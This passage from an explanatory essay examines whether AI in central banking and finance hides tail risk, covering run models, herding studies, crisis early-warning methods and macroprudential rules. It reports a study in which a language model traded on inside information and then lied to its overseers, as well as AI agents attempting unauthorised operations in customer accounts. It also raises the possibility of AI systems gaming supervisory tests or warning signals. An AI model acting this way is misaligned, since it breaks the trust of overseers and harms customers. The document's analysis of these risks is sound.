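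This shows that a learning system can handle a debt target. But government debt in the model follows a fixed equation, in which a steadier economy doesn't lead anyone to borrow more. High debt doesn't lower output either, so the system avoids it only because the designers penalised it in the loss function.

Researchers have also simulated bank leverage, though without an interest-rate setter. *Reinforcement Learning Policy Recommendation for Interbank Network Stability* (2022) trained a system to recommend how banks should lend to one another. Leverage stayed lower than under random recommendations, but that is a weak baseline, so the result mostly shows that such a simulator can be built.

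An economic model without AI gives some idea of what a better objective could achieve. Cowan, Gloria and colleagues (2026) compared an economy in which banks choose their own equity with one in which a planner chooses it and accounts for the danger fragile banks pose to each other. The planner held more equity, which halved the output lost to financial shocks. The planner could not improve on the banks' response to productivity shocks, and any extra equity left the economy more exposed to them. An AI policymaker that accounted for fragility would therefore probably have to accept slightly more ordinary volatility, and during calm periods would score worse than one that ignored fragility.

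No published study appears to have trained an AI to set interest rates in an economy where calm raises private leverage and leverage makes crises worse. Limited knowledge is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Designers have to specify how strongly leverage responds to calm, and Danielsson and colleagues' estimate rests on only 118 observations. If the designers set the response too low, the system will learn that calm adds almost no risk.

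Flak suggests two techniques from robotics for dealing with this kind of uncertainty. One is to train the policymaker in many versions of the simulator, so that it finds a policy that works tolerably in all of them. The other is to add an opponent, a second system trained to create the conditions that hurt the policymaker most. To apply the first technique to leverage, designers would simulate some economies where calm encourages heavy borrowing and others where it encourages hardly any. They would still have to choose how common each kind is. If the heavy-borrowing economies were very rare, the policymaker would be much like existing ones. If they were common, it would raise interest rates in most booms, including harmless ones.

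## What happens when banks and investors use AI too?

In the experiments with AI policymakers, either the policymaker or the household learned, while everyone else followed fixed rules. Real banks and investors are adopting AI at the same time as central banks, and this could create hidden tail risk even if no AI system ever set an interest rate. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025) is the closest published argument, by Jon Danielsson, who also worked on the study of quiet share markets, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. They expect AI to lower day-to-day volatility and raise tail risk. Their model gives good reasons to expect sharper and more likely runs, but much weaker reasons to expect calmer ordinary days.

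### A game of run or stay

The model is a game that investors play once, after a shock. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors who can run before it breaks. If θ is 0.25, a crisis happens when a quarter of investors run.

An investor who runs gets 0. An investor who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing the position, and receives b if there is no crisis. So staying earns b − c if there is no crisis and loses c if there is one.

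Investors don't know θ exactly, and each has a slightly different estimate of it. Each runs if their estimate is below a threshold θ*. An investor right at the threshold treats every share of runners from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so for them the system survives with probability θ and staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when θ = c/b, so θ* = c/b. If b is 1 and c is 0.3, θ* is 0.30.

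AI changes the threshold through speed. Suppose a share μ of investors are AI systems, which always get out if they try. Humans are slower and succeed only with probability p. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who get out if everyone tries to. The table uses c/b = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

| Share of AI investors (μ) | Investors who get out if all try | Threshold (θ*) |
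|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.18 |
| Half | 80% | 0.24 |
| All | 100% | 0.30 |

A crisis occurs if the system's strength is below θ*. A system with a strength of 0.20 therefore survives when all its investors are human but collapses when half are AI, even though its assets are the same. The human investors also run because they expect the AI systems to withdraw first.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on p. If people can already move their money so easily that p is 0.95, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.285 to 0.30. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew about a quarter of its deposits in one day in 2023 without AI agents. AI would probably matter more for households that leave their savings in the same account for years.

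### Runs with less warning

AI investors may also estimate the system's strength more accurately. This changes how many investors run on either side of the threshold, but doesn't move the threshold itself. The next table applies the model's equations to a threshold of 0.30.

| Strength of the system | Share who run if estimates can be off by 0.1 | Share who run if estimates can be off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
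| 0.32 | 20% | None |
| 0.28 | 40% | All |

With either level of accuracy, the system survives at 0.32 and fails at 0.28. But a system close to failure loses a fifth of its investors when the estimates are poor, which would alarm its supervisors, and shows no sign of trouble when the estimates are good. Partial runs could help supervisors, much as mild recessions help lenders by showing them which borrowers are weak.

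Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI systems to rely on much the same data and designs. Theory predicts that when investors share accurate public information and have little of their own, those in a system of middling strength will either all stay or all run, depending on what they expect the others to do. A small piece of false news could then start a crisis.

Investors play the game only once and it has no prices, so it can't show whether AI lowers volatility on ordinary days. Its closest result is that well-informed investors don't run from a sound system. Otherwise, the claim about lower volatility depends on Danielsson and Uthemann's separate reasoning that AI can absorb minor disturbances. They cite research showing that algorithmic trading usually makes assets easier to trade, and other research showing that fast automated traders struggle when many assets are hit at once. These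 findings make the claim plausible, but neither is about today's AI.

The game also doesn't show that calm leads to debt, because it takes the system's strength as given. Calm on its own might even help. If it made financing cheaper and cut c from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold in an all-AI market would drop from 0.30 to 0.20. The danger would return if banks responded by taking on more short-term debt and this pushed the system's strength below 0.20.

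### Trust earned on routine decisions

Banks use the term "wrong-way risk" for exposure that grows as the danger grows. Danielsson and Uthemann think the way people come to trust AI creates a new kind of wrong-way risk. A bank starts by giving an AI system simple, repetitive tasks. The system does them well, so the bank gives it harder ones, until it is making decisions that could ruin the bank. The system is least reliable in a crisis, when those decisions matter most, because every crisis differs in its details and nobody has data on how future regulators and politicians will react.

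A good track record can't reveal this problem. Suppose a bank compares an AI system with its staff on 10,000 ordinary decisions. The system gets 99% right and the staff 97%, which puts the system ahead by 200 decisions. But on a decision in a crisis, the system has a 50% chance of being right and the staff 70%. The bank would have to live through many crises to discover that difference. Keeping a person in charge of important decisions would help, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that banks would keep doing so while competitors moved faster by letting AI decide.

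Economists writing for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, share part of this worry. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) write that AI's predictions of extreme events "can be poor or simply non-existent". They add that newer generative AI may be better at imagining events outside the historical record, though its predictions of such events are untested.

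The relevant comparison, though, is between AI and people in a crisis, not between AI in a crisis and AI on a normal day. Bankers did badly in 2007 too. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has at least been trained on accounts of many more crises than any banker has lived through. Danielsson and Uthemann make a good case that banks would trust AI too much, but a weaker one that it would do worse than the people it replaced.

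They also mention one way wrong-way risk could build up before a crisis. Lenders protect themselves by asking investors for a margin, a deposit that covers the first losses on a position. An AI system trained on quiet years might set margins too low and let investors borrow more, as rules that tie leverage to recent volatility do.

### What simulated investors did

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, ECB, May 2026) describes an experiment that put AI systems in charge of shares in an imaginary investment fund. Each had to decide whether to redeem its shares early or wait. If many redeem, waiting becomes less attractive, as in a bank run. Theory predicts that everyone redeems when the fund's investments are weak enough and nobody does when they are strong enough. In between, either outcome is possible.

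Half of the experiment used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for each choice. When the fund's investments could not default, these systems did roughly what theory predicts. With default risk, they all redeemed, even when the investments were so strong that redeeming made no sense.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Suppose waiting pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.8, while redeeming always pays 1. A system has correctly scored waiting at 1.8, and moves this score halfway towards each new result. One default cuts the score to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, so the system redeems, and because it rarely waits again, it seldom gets the chance to correct the score.

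The language models never redeemed when the investments were strong, and default risk hardly affected them because they reasoned about average outcomes. Their weakness was in the middle range, where identical models with identical instructions came to different conclusions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some didn't. Anand and colleagues saw this by analysing the reasoning the models wrote out before each decision.

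Giving each language model slightly different private information made the models' decisions more consistent. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's theory, in which investors with only shared information have nothing to help them settle on one outcome. Private information didn't help the Q-learning systems, which kept redeeming too much, according to *Ex Machina*, the longer working paper.

So the kind of AI seems to matter as much as the fact that investors use it. The experiment doesn't test whether calm periods increase risk, since the investors can't borrow and the danger of default doesn't change while they learn. But it does suggest how that could happen. Q-learning systems trained in an economy without defaults would have no reason to redeem early, and many of them might then learn to run after the first few defaults. This is an inference, and traders could avoid the problem by also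 training their systems on older data.

### Would different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Danielsson and Uthemann call it "risk monoculture" when apparently different institutions see risk in the same way. They expect AI to encourage it because successful designs spread, a few companies sell the same data to everyone, and only the largest banks can afford to build their own systems. When investors disagree, some buy what others are selling, which limits the fall in prices.

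Some evidence suggests that buying AI from different companies wouldn't be enough to stop banks from trading alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between the asset's price and its value, recent price movements, and analysts' opinions. It then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value explained, and compared the rest. More capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour, which does nothing to bring prices back in line with value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were.

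Seven models form only 21 pairs, and few of those can share a provider, so the experiment could easily have missed a real provider effect. If the result holds up, shared errors will get worse as AI improves, regardless of provider. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) instead attributes the risk to dependence on a shared underlying model, and shows mathematically that adding more AI agents built on that model can't diversify the risk away.

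However, when economists repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people, the models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. They did herd when the instructions pushed them to maximise profit, which is what a trading firm would ask for.

### The crash of 1987

Automated protection against losses has failed in a crisis before. In the 1980s, many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fell to keep a fund's value from dropping below a chosen floor.

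Suppose a fund has 100, wants to keep at least 90, and always holds shares worth five times the difference. It starts with 50 in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund drops to 95 and can hold only 25 in shares, so it has to sell 20 of the remaining 45. This works well for one fund, but when many funds do it together, their sales push prices down, and the formula then requires them to sell more. If prices fall by more than 20% before the fund can sell, it ends up with less than 90. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in a day.

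Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) goes too far in attributing the 1987 crash to portfolio insurance, an early form of trading by algorithm. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used it. Gennotte and Leland (1990), whose work Danielsson and Uthemann cite, explain its role better. In their account, other investors couldn't tell that a formula was behind the selling, so they took it as a sign of bad news and wouldn't buy. Leland, who had helped invent the strategy, and Gennotte argue that the same sales would have done much less harm if everyone had known about them in advance.

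Portfolio insurance also encouraged its users to hold more shares because they thought they could always sell in time. AI trading systems might give investors the same confidence, and their sales would be harder to announce in advance because even their owners may not know what the systems would sell.

### How worried are the authorities?

AI has caused no known bank run so far. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk work such as research, and that consumers mostly let it recommend purchases but not pay for them. She warns that both could change quickly.

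US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could notice a better interest rate or a worrying market signal and move customers' deposits on their own, fast enough to cause a bank run within minutes. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), he said large banks had already caught AI agents attempting unauthorised operations in customers' accounts. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that he also raised the problem of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data.

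The ECB discussed AI in an October speech, *Where AI risks meet* (2026), and in two special features in November's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The review presents AI as less of a danger to banks than Danielsson and Uthemann do. In its foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, lists high share valuations, growing debt at AI companies, cyberattacks and reliance on a few providers as risks, but not runs by AI investors. He considers euro-area banks "strongly positioned to absorb shocks" because of their liquid assets, capital and profits.

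Some ECB staff are more concerned. One of the special features, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), found that shared AI technology could expose firms to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. It called for better data on AI use and changes to market safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Cornelia Holthausen, another ECB official, said the same week that rapid advances in AI posed several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

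Cecchetti and colleagues are also fairly calm. They think recalibrating existing rules is "likely sufficient", mainly by raising capital and liquidity requirements to allow for faster crises. They concede that risks from similar models or a few dominant providers may require more fundamental changes. The speed of a crisis matters for the ECB's confidence in the banks. The main international liquidity rule requires banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If AI agents could compress those withdrawals into an hour, a bank would need assets it could turn into cash that quickly, and a buffer that looks ample today might not be enough.

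### Should rescues be automatic?

Danielsson and Uthemann think the authorities are falling behind private firms in AI. They want central banks and regulators to build or share in powerful AI systems, and to keep a register of the AI that financial firms use for critical work. They also propose linking the authorities' systems directly to private ones, so that a central bank could ask banks' AI systems how they would respond to a rescue plan, add up the answers, revise the plan and ask again.

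One problem is that the models' answers might not be honest. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded illegally on inside information, then lied about it to its overseers. In June 2026 the BIS started *Project Logos* (2026), which lets central banks watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market instead of relying on a model's account of what it would do.

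Their most consequential proposal is emergency lending that starts automatically, because an AI-driven run may be over before officials can meet. If the central bank predictably steps in once prices have dropped by 10%, AI systems have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only if prices drop further.

The game can show why this might work. In an all-AI market with b at 1 and c at 0.3, a facility that pays 0.1 in a crisis to investors who stayed lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.22 (0.2/0.9). A system with a strength of 0.25 would then survive instead of collapsing. The central bank may never have to pay anything, because the promise is enough to stop the run.

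But the promise also makes borrowing safer. If banks respond by relying more on short-term debt, and the system's strength drops from 0.25 to 0.20, the run happens anyway and the central bank has to pay too. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that automatic lending can stop runs, but their game can't show how banks would respond to it in the years before a run. Experience with deposit insurance suggests that protected banks take more risk in good times.

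A published trigger would be especially easy to borrow against. If an asset could fall by 30% without central bank support, a cautious investor would keep leverage to about 3. If the central bank guarantees that the price won't fall by more than 10%, the same investor can go to almost 10. If the guarantee then failed, perhaps because a court blocked it or the losses exceeded a legal limit, the 30% fall would cost about three times the investor's equity. Portfolio insurance failed its users in much the same way, although a central bank, unlike a pension fund, can create money to keep its promise.

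Leaving the decision to officials avoids some of this, because investors can't count on a rescue when they borrow. But officials may act too slowly. A central bank's own AI system could act within seconds without a published trigger, which would keep investors somewhat uncertain. They would still learn something from each rescue about when the system intervenes, and the better it was at preventing crises, the more confidently they would borrow.

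## Can machine learning detect a crisis before it happens?

Runs are the last stage of a build-up that usually takes years, so a good enough AI system might notice the danger long before any bank needed rescuing, and the tail risk would not be hidden. Debt and asset prices grew fast before about two thirds of recent crises, and simple statistics can detect that growth. But most of these warnings are not followed by a crisis within three years. Machine learning has improved on the simple statistics less than one might expect, mainly because it has so few crises to learn from.

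### A signal anyone can calculate

In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a sample with 50 banking crises. They put a country in the business "red zone" when, over three years, the debt of its non-financial firms grows by more than 9% of GDP (the top fifth of the sample) and share prices rise by more than about 30% after inflation (the top third). The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way. When neither debt nor prices had grown unusually fast, a crisis began within three years about 7% of the time.

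| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Share with a crisis in the next three years | Crises that came after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either, with looser cut-offs | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

A crisis is much more likely when business debt grows fast and share prices boom together than when only one of these happens. The chance was about 19% after fast debt growth without a share price boom, and 11% after a share price boom with average debt growth. Greenwood and colleagues take the combination as a sign that lenders have become more willing to lend, not just that firms have more use for the money.

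A looser cut-off misses fewer crises but raises more false alarms. The "either" signal misses 18 of the 50 crises, and 109 of its 170 warnings are false, meaning that no crisis followed within three years. The looser version misses only nine crises, but four out of five of its warnings are false. Some of the false alarms were just too early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, but the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis came in 2007, more than three years later.

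The signal also improves when it includes other countries. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Taking that into account, Greenwood and colleagues put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and it had one in 2008.

This is good evidence that the kind of build-up Minsky described need not stay hidden. But the signal detects fast growth, and a long calm might produce slow growth instead. If business debt rose by 2% of GDP every year, it would rise by 6% of GDP in three years, well short of the cut-off, and by 40% of GDP in twenty years without ever triggering the signal. The signal also excludes the debts of banks and investment funds, so it would not show the leveraged bets on government bonds that nearly broke that market in 2020.

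### How to score a forecast

A flexible enough model can memorise every past crisis and still fail to predict the next one. Forecasters therefore test models out of sample, on years that weren't used to fit them. To see how a model would have done in early 2006, they fit it only to data available by then, record its forecast, move forward one quarter and repeat.

A model can learn only from quarters whose outcomes were known when the forecast was made. Suppose it estimates the chance that a crisis will start in five to twelve quarters. In early 2006, nobody could know whether a crisis would start within that window after mid-2003, because the twelve quarters weren't over. The model's training data therefore have to stop three years before the forecast.

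One common score, relative usefulness, weighs the two kinds of mistake. If they matter equally,

usefulness = 1 − (share of pre-crisis quarters missed + share of quiet quarters with a false alarm).

A model that misses 20% of pre-crisis quarters and raises false alarms in 20% of quiet quarters scores 0.6. A model that always warns or never warns scores 0, and a model with a negative score does worse than either.

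Another score, the AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But a model that raised its estimate from 0 to 0.001% before every crisis would also score 1, even though nobody would act on an estimate that low.

### Does machine learning do better?

*An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) compared four machine-learning methods with logistic regression, a much older technique that adds up weighted indicators and converts the sum into a probability. The study used ten indicators, including credit, house prices, investment and the current account, for 15 rich countries since 1970, with an out-of-sample test from 2005 to 2016.

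| Method | Usefulness on the data it learned from | Usefulness out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares with similar past quarters) | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between the two kinds of quarter) | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest fitted the past almost perfectly, but in the years that followed it did no better than a rule that always warns of a crisis. The data's 171 pre-crisis quarters come from only 22 crises. Neighbouring quarters in one country look almost the same, so a flexible method can learn to recognise Sweden in 1990 without learning anything about crises in general.

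Near-perfect scores are suspicious. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the rest. A forecaster who knew these odds exactly would still score only 0.6, because chance partly determines which quarters have a crisis. A model that scores 0.99 has also fitted the chance outcomes in its data.

Logistic regression still performed best overall when Beutel and colleagues changed the list of crises, the way they measured booms and the starting year, though other methods did better in some comparisons. But the global crisis of 2007–08 dominates the test period, so the comparison largely measures how well each method would have predicted that one crisis.

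*Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result. Most of its machine-learning models beat logistic regression out of sample, using data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. In the published version, the best model had an AUROC of 0.87, a modest gain over 0.82 for logistic regression. The longer record may explain why the results differ, since flexible methods need more examples. The most important predictors were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates).

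*Answering the Queen* (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2020) has the most impressive result. Its title refers to Queen Elizabeth II, who asked economists in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The method combines 26 forecasting models and keeps shifting weight towards those that have forecast well. In a simplified version, each model's weight is proportional to e^(−η × its past losses), where losses measure forecast errors and η sets how strongly the weights respond to them. If η is 1 and two models have losses of 1 and 3, the better one gets 88% of the weight.

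The system was trained on French data up to mid-2001, a period that included a property and banking crisis in the early 1990s. Its estimate of crisis risk stayed low until the end of 2004, jumped in early 2005 and reached 100% well before the crisis of 2008. Its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for a plain average of the 26 models it combines. But the French test contains only one systemic crisis. Three other ways of updating the models' weights scored between 0.70 and 0.92, and the weakest mostly predicted the euro-area crisis of 2011, which the official list does not count as systemic for France.

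The method is also mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well in the long run as the best fixed mix of its models, whatever process generates crises. Over short periods, the guarantee is weak. For the basic version, the total shortfall over T quarters with N models is at most ln(N)/η + ηT/2, where η is the learning rate. With the best choice of η, this limit is √(2T ln N), or about 22 for 26 models and the 73 quarters tested, which is 0.30 a quarter. The best fixed mix had an average squared error of about 0.08, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting a 50% chance of crisis every quarter. The system did far better than its guarantee, but reducing the permitted shortfall to 0.05 a quarter would take about 650 years of data.

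### Learning from 23 crises

Jon Danielsson thinks AI will not overcome this shortage. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical rich country has a systemic crisis one year in 43. At that rate, 50 years of data from 20 countries would include about 23 crises. Many crises are also linked. In Beutel and colleagues' data, only 13 of the 22 crises came before the global financial crisis.

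With so few crises, it is hard to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Suppose a model detects 15 of the 23 crises. If the crises were independent, the usual 95% range for its true detection rate would run from about 46% to 85%. Another model that detected 18 might be better or just luckier. A broader definition of a crisis helps a little. Greenwood and colleagues, who use one, count about 40 crises in 1,000 country-years.

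Daily market data don't make up for the shortage of data on crises. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that they come from the middle of the distribution of outcomes, not the tails. A system can study millions of ordinary trades and learn nothing about what happens when every bank tries to sell at once.

Danielsson and Uthemann's point that crises differ in their details also applies to detecting them. All crises involve high leverage, a scramble for safety and too little information about who is in trouble, but supervisors learn only afterwards which data mattered. In 2008 the data that mattered were on securitised American mortgages. Banks had kept the slices of these whose risk they modelled worst.

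This argument gives strong reason to doubt that models can predict how a crisis will unfold, but less reason to doubt that they can predict that one is likely. The red zone flagged the United States five years ahead without any information about mortgage securities. Fouliard, Rey and Stavrakeva (2022), in *Is this Time Different?*, report that models of the same general kind can predict both the Great Depression of 1929 and the crises of this century out of sample. Crises a lifetime apart must therefore have something measurable in common. The paper also reports that the models rarely give false alarms during the tightly regulated decades after the Second World War.

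Danielsson and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. But that is true only if authorities act on the risks they see. Rajan's 2005 warning changed little, so part of the risk in 2008 was ignored more than hidden.

The best case for AI may be that it could detect some risks without learning from past crises. If supervisors knew what every bank owned and owed, a system could calculate which banks would fail if house prices fell by 20%. In 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for mortgage securities, and legal barriers still stop many authorities from sharing data, sometimes even between departments of one central bank. Removing those barriers might reveal more than a better forecasting method would. The system would still have to guess how banks would react to their losses, and there is less data on that than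 on anything else the calculation needs.

A machine learning model would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 possible weak points, of which five are real. If it detects 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, supervisors get about 100 false alarms and four or five true ones.

### Has the model already seen the answer?

A forecasting test is unreliable if the model uses information that would not have been available at the time, a problem called leakage. For example, Greenwood and colleagues' cut-offs for "fast" growth depend on the whole record, including years after each warning. When they recalculated the cut-offs using only past data, the extra crisis risk over three years fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for the business red zone and from 30 to 24 for the household one, so hindsight accounted for only part of the result. The result for businesses also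 hardly changed when they left out everything after 2000.

Cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hide part of the data and test the model on it, can also cause leakage. If they hide Spain in 2006 but train the model on Spain in 2005 and Ireland in 2006, the training data nearly reveal the answer. Beutel and colleagues think this inflated some earlier results in favour of machine learning. Economic statistics can cause leakage too, because agencies revise them later using information that wasn't available at the time. Fouliard and colleagues repeated their French and British tests with the figures available at the time. This halved the number of variables, but they report that the method still worked.

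The problem is much worse for language models. The training data of a recent model includes thousands of accounts of the 2008 crisis, so if someone asks it to judge Ireland's banks as of 2006, it already has the information that they collapsed. Removing the country's name may not help, since the model could identify Ireland from the figures. Telling it to ignore later events is no safeguard either.

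A fair test of a language model would use only crises that began after its training data ended. At one crisis per country every 43 years, 20 countries have about one every two years, and fewer if crises cluster, so a new model would be out of date before a handful had occurred. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before, say, 2000, but it would have much less training data and would be a poor proxy for the newest systems. So even if a language model is better at spotting a build-up than any of the methods above, researchers may be unable to prove it.

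### When a warning changes what it measures

This section has so far assumed that the forecaster only observes the economy. Once an authority publishes a warning signal or bases rules on it, people have a reason to change their behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control.

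Borrowing can shift into forms that the warning signal doesn't measure. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson warns that banks' AI systems could find "leverage that does not show up as leverage", or get a portfolio through a supervisor's test without changing its real risk. This doesn't require breaking any rule. For example, an investor can put down a deposit of 5 on a contract to buy shares worth 100. The investor then has the same gains and losses as someone who bought the shares with 5 of their own money and 95 of borrowed money, a leverage of 20, but credit statistics record no loan. If the private sector's AI is better at finding such workarounds than the authorities' AI is at closing them, measured debt could look safe while the risk of a crisis grew.

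An AI policymaker could make a crisis-warning signal less reliable. Bluwstein and colleagues found that the slope of the yield curve helps predict crises, and a central bank strongly influences that slope through the short-term rate. A system rewarded for keeping predicted risk low might cut the short-term rate, which would usually steepen the curve and lower the warning model's estimate, while cheaper credit encouraged more borrowing. This scenario is an inference, and designers could prevent it by keeping the warning model out of the policymaker's reward.

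A warning could also cause the crisis it predicts. In the game of run or stay, if staying costs 0.3 and returns 1 when there is no crisis, an investor should stay as long as the chance of a crisis is below 70%. If a trusted model announced 75%, everyone would leave and the crisis would be certain. More accurate models make this more likely, because their estimates are more often close to 0 or 100%. Danielsson adds that lower thresholds for action can make institutions leave at the same time. The danger is greatest for warnings about the next few days. It is smaller for the red zone, which typically appears about three years before a crisis, when investors still have time to profit from the boom. American investors mostly kept buying between 2002 and 2006.

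If an authority acts on a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, a crisis followed 61 of the 170 warnings (36%) within three years. Had policymakers prevented half of those crises, the figure would be about 18%, and a model fitted to that history would underestimate the danger of booms by half.

In the extreme case, an AI policymaker might always step in, as in Boissay and colleagues' model. The economy's history would then contain no crises, however close some had been, and a warning system trained only on that history would learn that nothing predicts one.

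## Can macroprudential policy keep the calm without the build-up?

Macroprudential policy limits risk in the financial system as a whole, through rules such as minimum equity for banks and caps on mortgages. Governments can use these rules to limit leverage without waiting for a warning. Such policy is the strongest counterargument to the fear of hidden tail risk, because a country could use one set of tools to keep output and inflation steady and another to stop people from borrowing more in response. In European data, these rules have made bad outcomes milder with little loss of ordinary growth. The gains are modest, though, and they shrink when lending moves to firms outside the rules or when governments relax the rules in a boom.

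### How a cap on leverage would work

A lender that holds equity equal to 2.5 standard deviations of its asset returns doubles its leverage from 10 to 20 when volatility falls from 4% to 2%, and an 8% fall in its assets then wipes it out. If the law caps leverage at 10, the same fall costs the lender 80% of its equity, as it would have before the calm. The lender is also safer in ordinary years than it was before the calm, because a fall of one standard deviation now costs 20% of its equity instead of 40%. The cap limits the lender only when volatility is below 4%. At 5%, it would choose a leverage of 8 on its own.

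The cap makes the bank safer but lowers its owners' returns in quiet years. In the earlier example of two banks, the one with a leverage of 10 earned 9% a year on its equity and the one with a leverage of 20 earned 14%. By finding a way around the cap, the owners could gain those 5 percentage points in every quiet year.

Banks can get around a leverage limit by buying riskier assets. A bank that must keep its leverage at 10 can switch to assets twice as volatile, and if those fall by 16% in a crisis, it loses 160% of its equity. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang tested this on a large sample of EU banks in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. They found that banks constrained by a leverage limit did take more risk, but that their extra equity more than made up for it.

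### The limits countries use

The international Basel III rules require banks to hold capital, mostly equity, equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a permanent buffer of 2.5%. Risk weights can hide leverage, as they did before 2008, so a second rule requires capital of at least 3% of all assets, regardless of risk. That allows leverage of up to about 33. The cap of 10 in the example is more than three times as strict.

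The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. Banks normally get a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets would need 10.5 of capital without the buffer and 13 with the full buffer. If the authorities release the buffer in a slump, the bank can lose 2.5 without having to cut its lending. If it has no losses, its 13 of capital can support about 124 of risk-weighted assets.

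Some countries now build up part of the buffer before there is any sign of a boom. Spain's central bank sets it at zero after a crisis, raises it in steps of 0.25 percentage points to 1% when risk is normal, and goes higher only when risk is high (Funcas, 2024).

Borrower limits apply to households instead of banks. They cap a mortgage relative to the value of the house or the borrower's income, or they cap the share of income that goes on repayments. A limit of 80% of the house's value allows a bigger loan when house prices rise, and a limit on repayments allows a bigger loan when interest rates fall. For example, 1,000 a month for 30 years repays a loan of about 186,000 at 5% interest, but 237,000 at 3%. Only the cap on debt relative to income stays the same when prices rise or rates fall. It would also restrain couples who outbid each other by borrowing more, since a limit of four and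 a half times income would stop anyone from borrowing six times theirs.

### What happened in Spain

Spain tried something close to a countercyclical buffer before the 2008 crisis. From 2000, its banks had to set aside part of their profits in good times to cover losses that had not yet appeared on any particular loan. These "dynamic provisions" affected some banks much more than others, depending on the kinds of loans they made. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, compared how different banks treated the same firm, as they did in their study of interest rates.

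In the boom, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did. But the firms borrowed elsewhere, and three quarters after the rule began, their total borrowing had not discernibly fallen. Their size, employment and chances of survival hadn't changed either.

In the crisis, firms could not switch banks so easily, and the provisions made a large difference. For each extra percentage point of provisions a firm's banks held going into the crisis, the firm's credit growth was 10 percentage points higher, its employment growth was 2.7 points higher, and its chance of survival was 1 point higher. When a firm applied to a new bank, its chance of getting a loan was 9.4 points higher if that bank had an extra point of provisions.

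The Spanish rule therefore softened the bust much more than it restrained the boom, which counts against expecting buffers to stop leverage from rising. The buffers were also far too small for the crisis that came. Spanish unemployment rose above 23%, and in 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro-area countries to rescue its banks. The study covers lending to firms, but much of Spain's trouble came from property.

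### Do the limits make bad outcomes milder?

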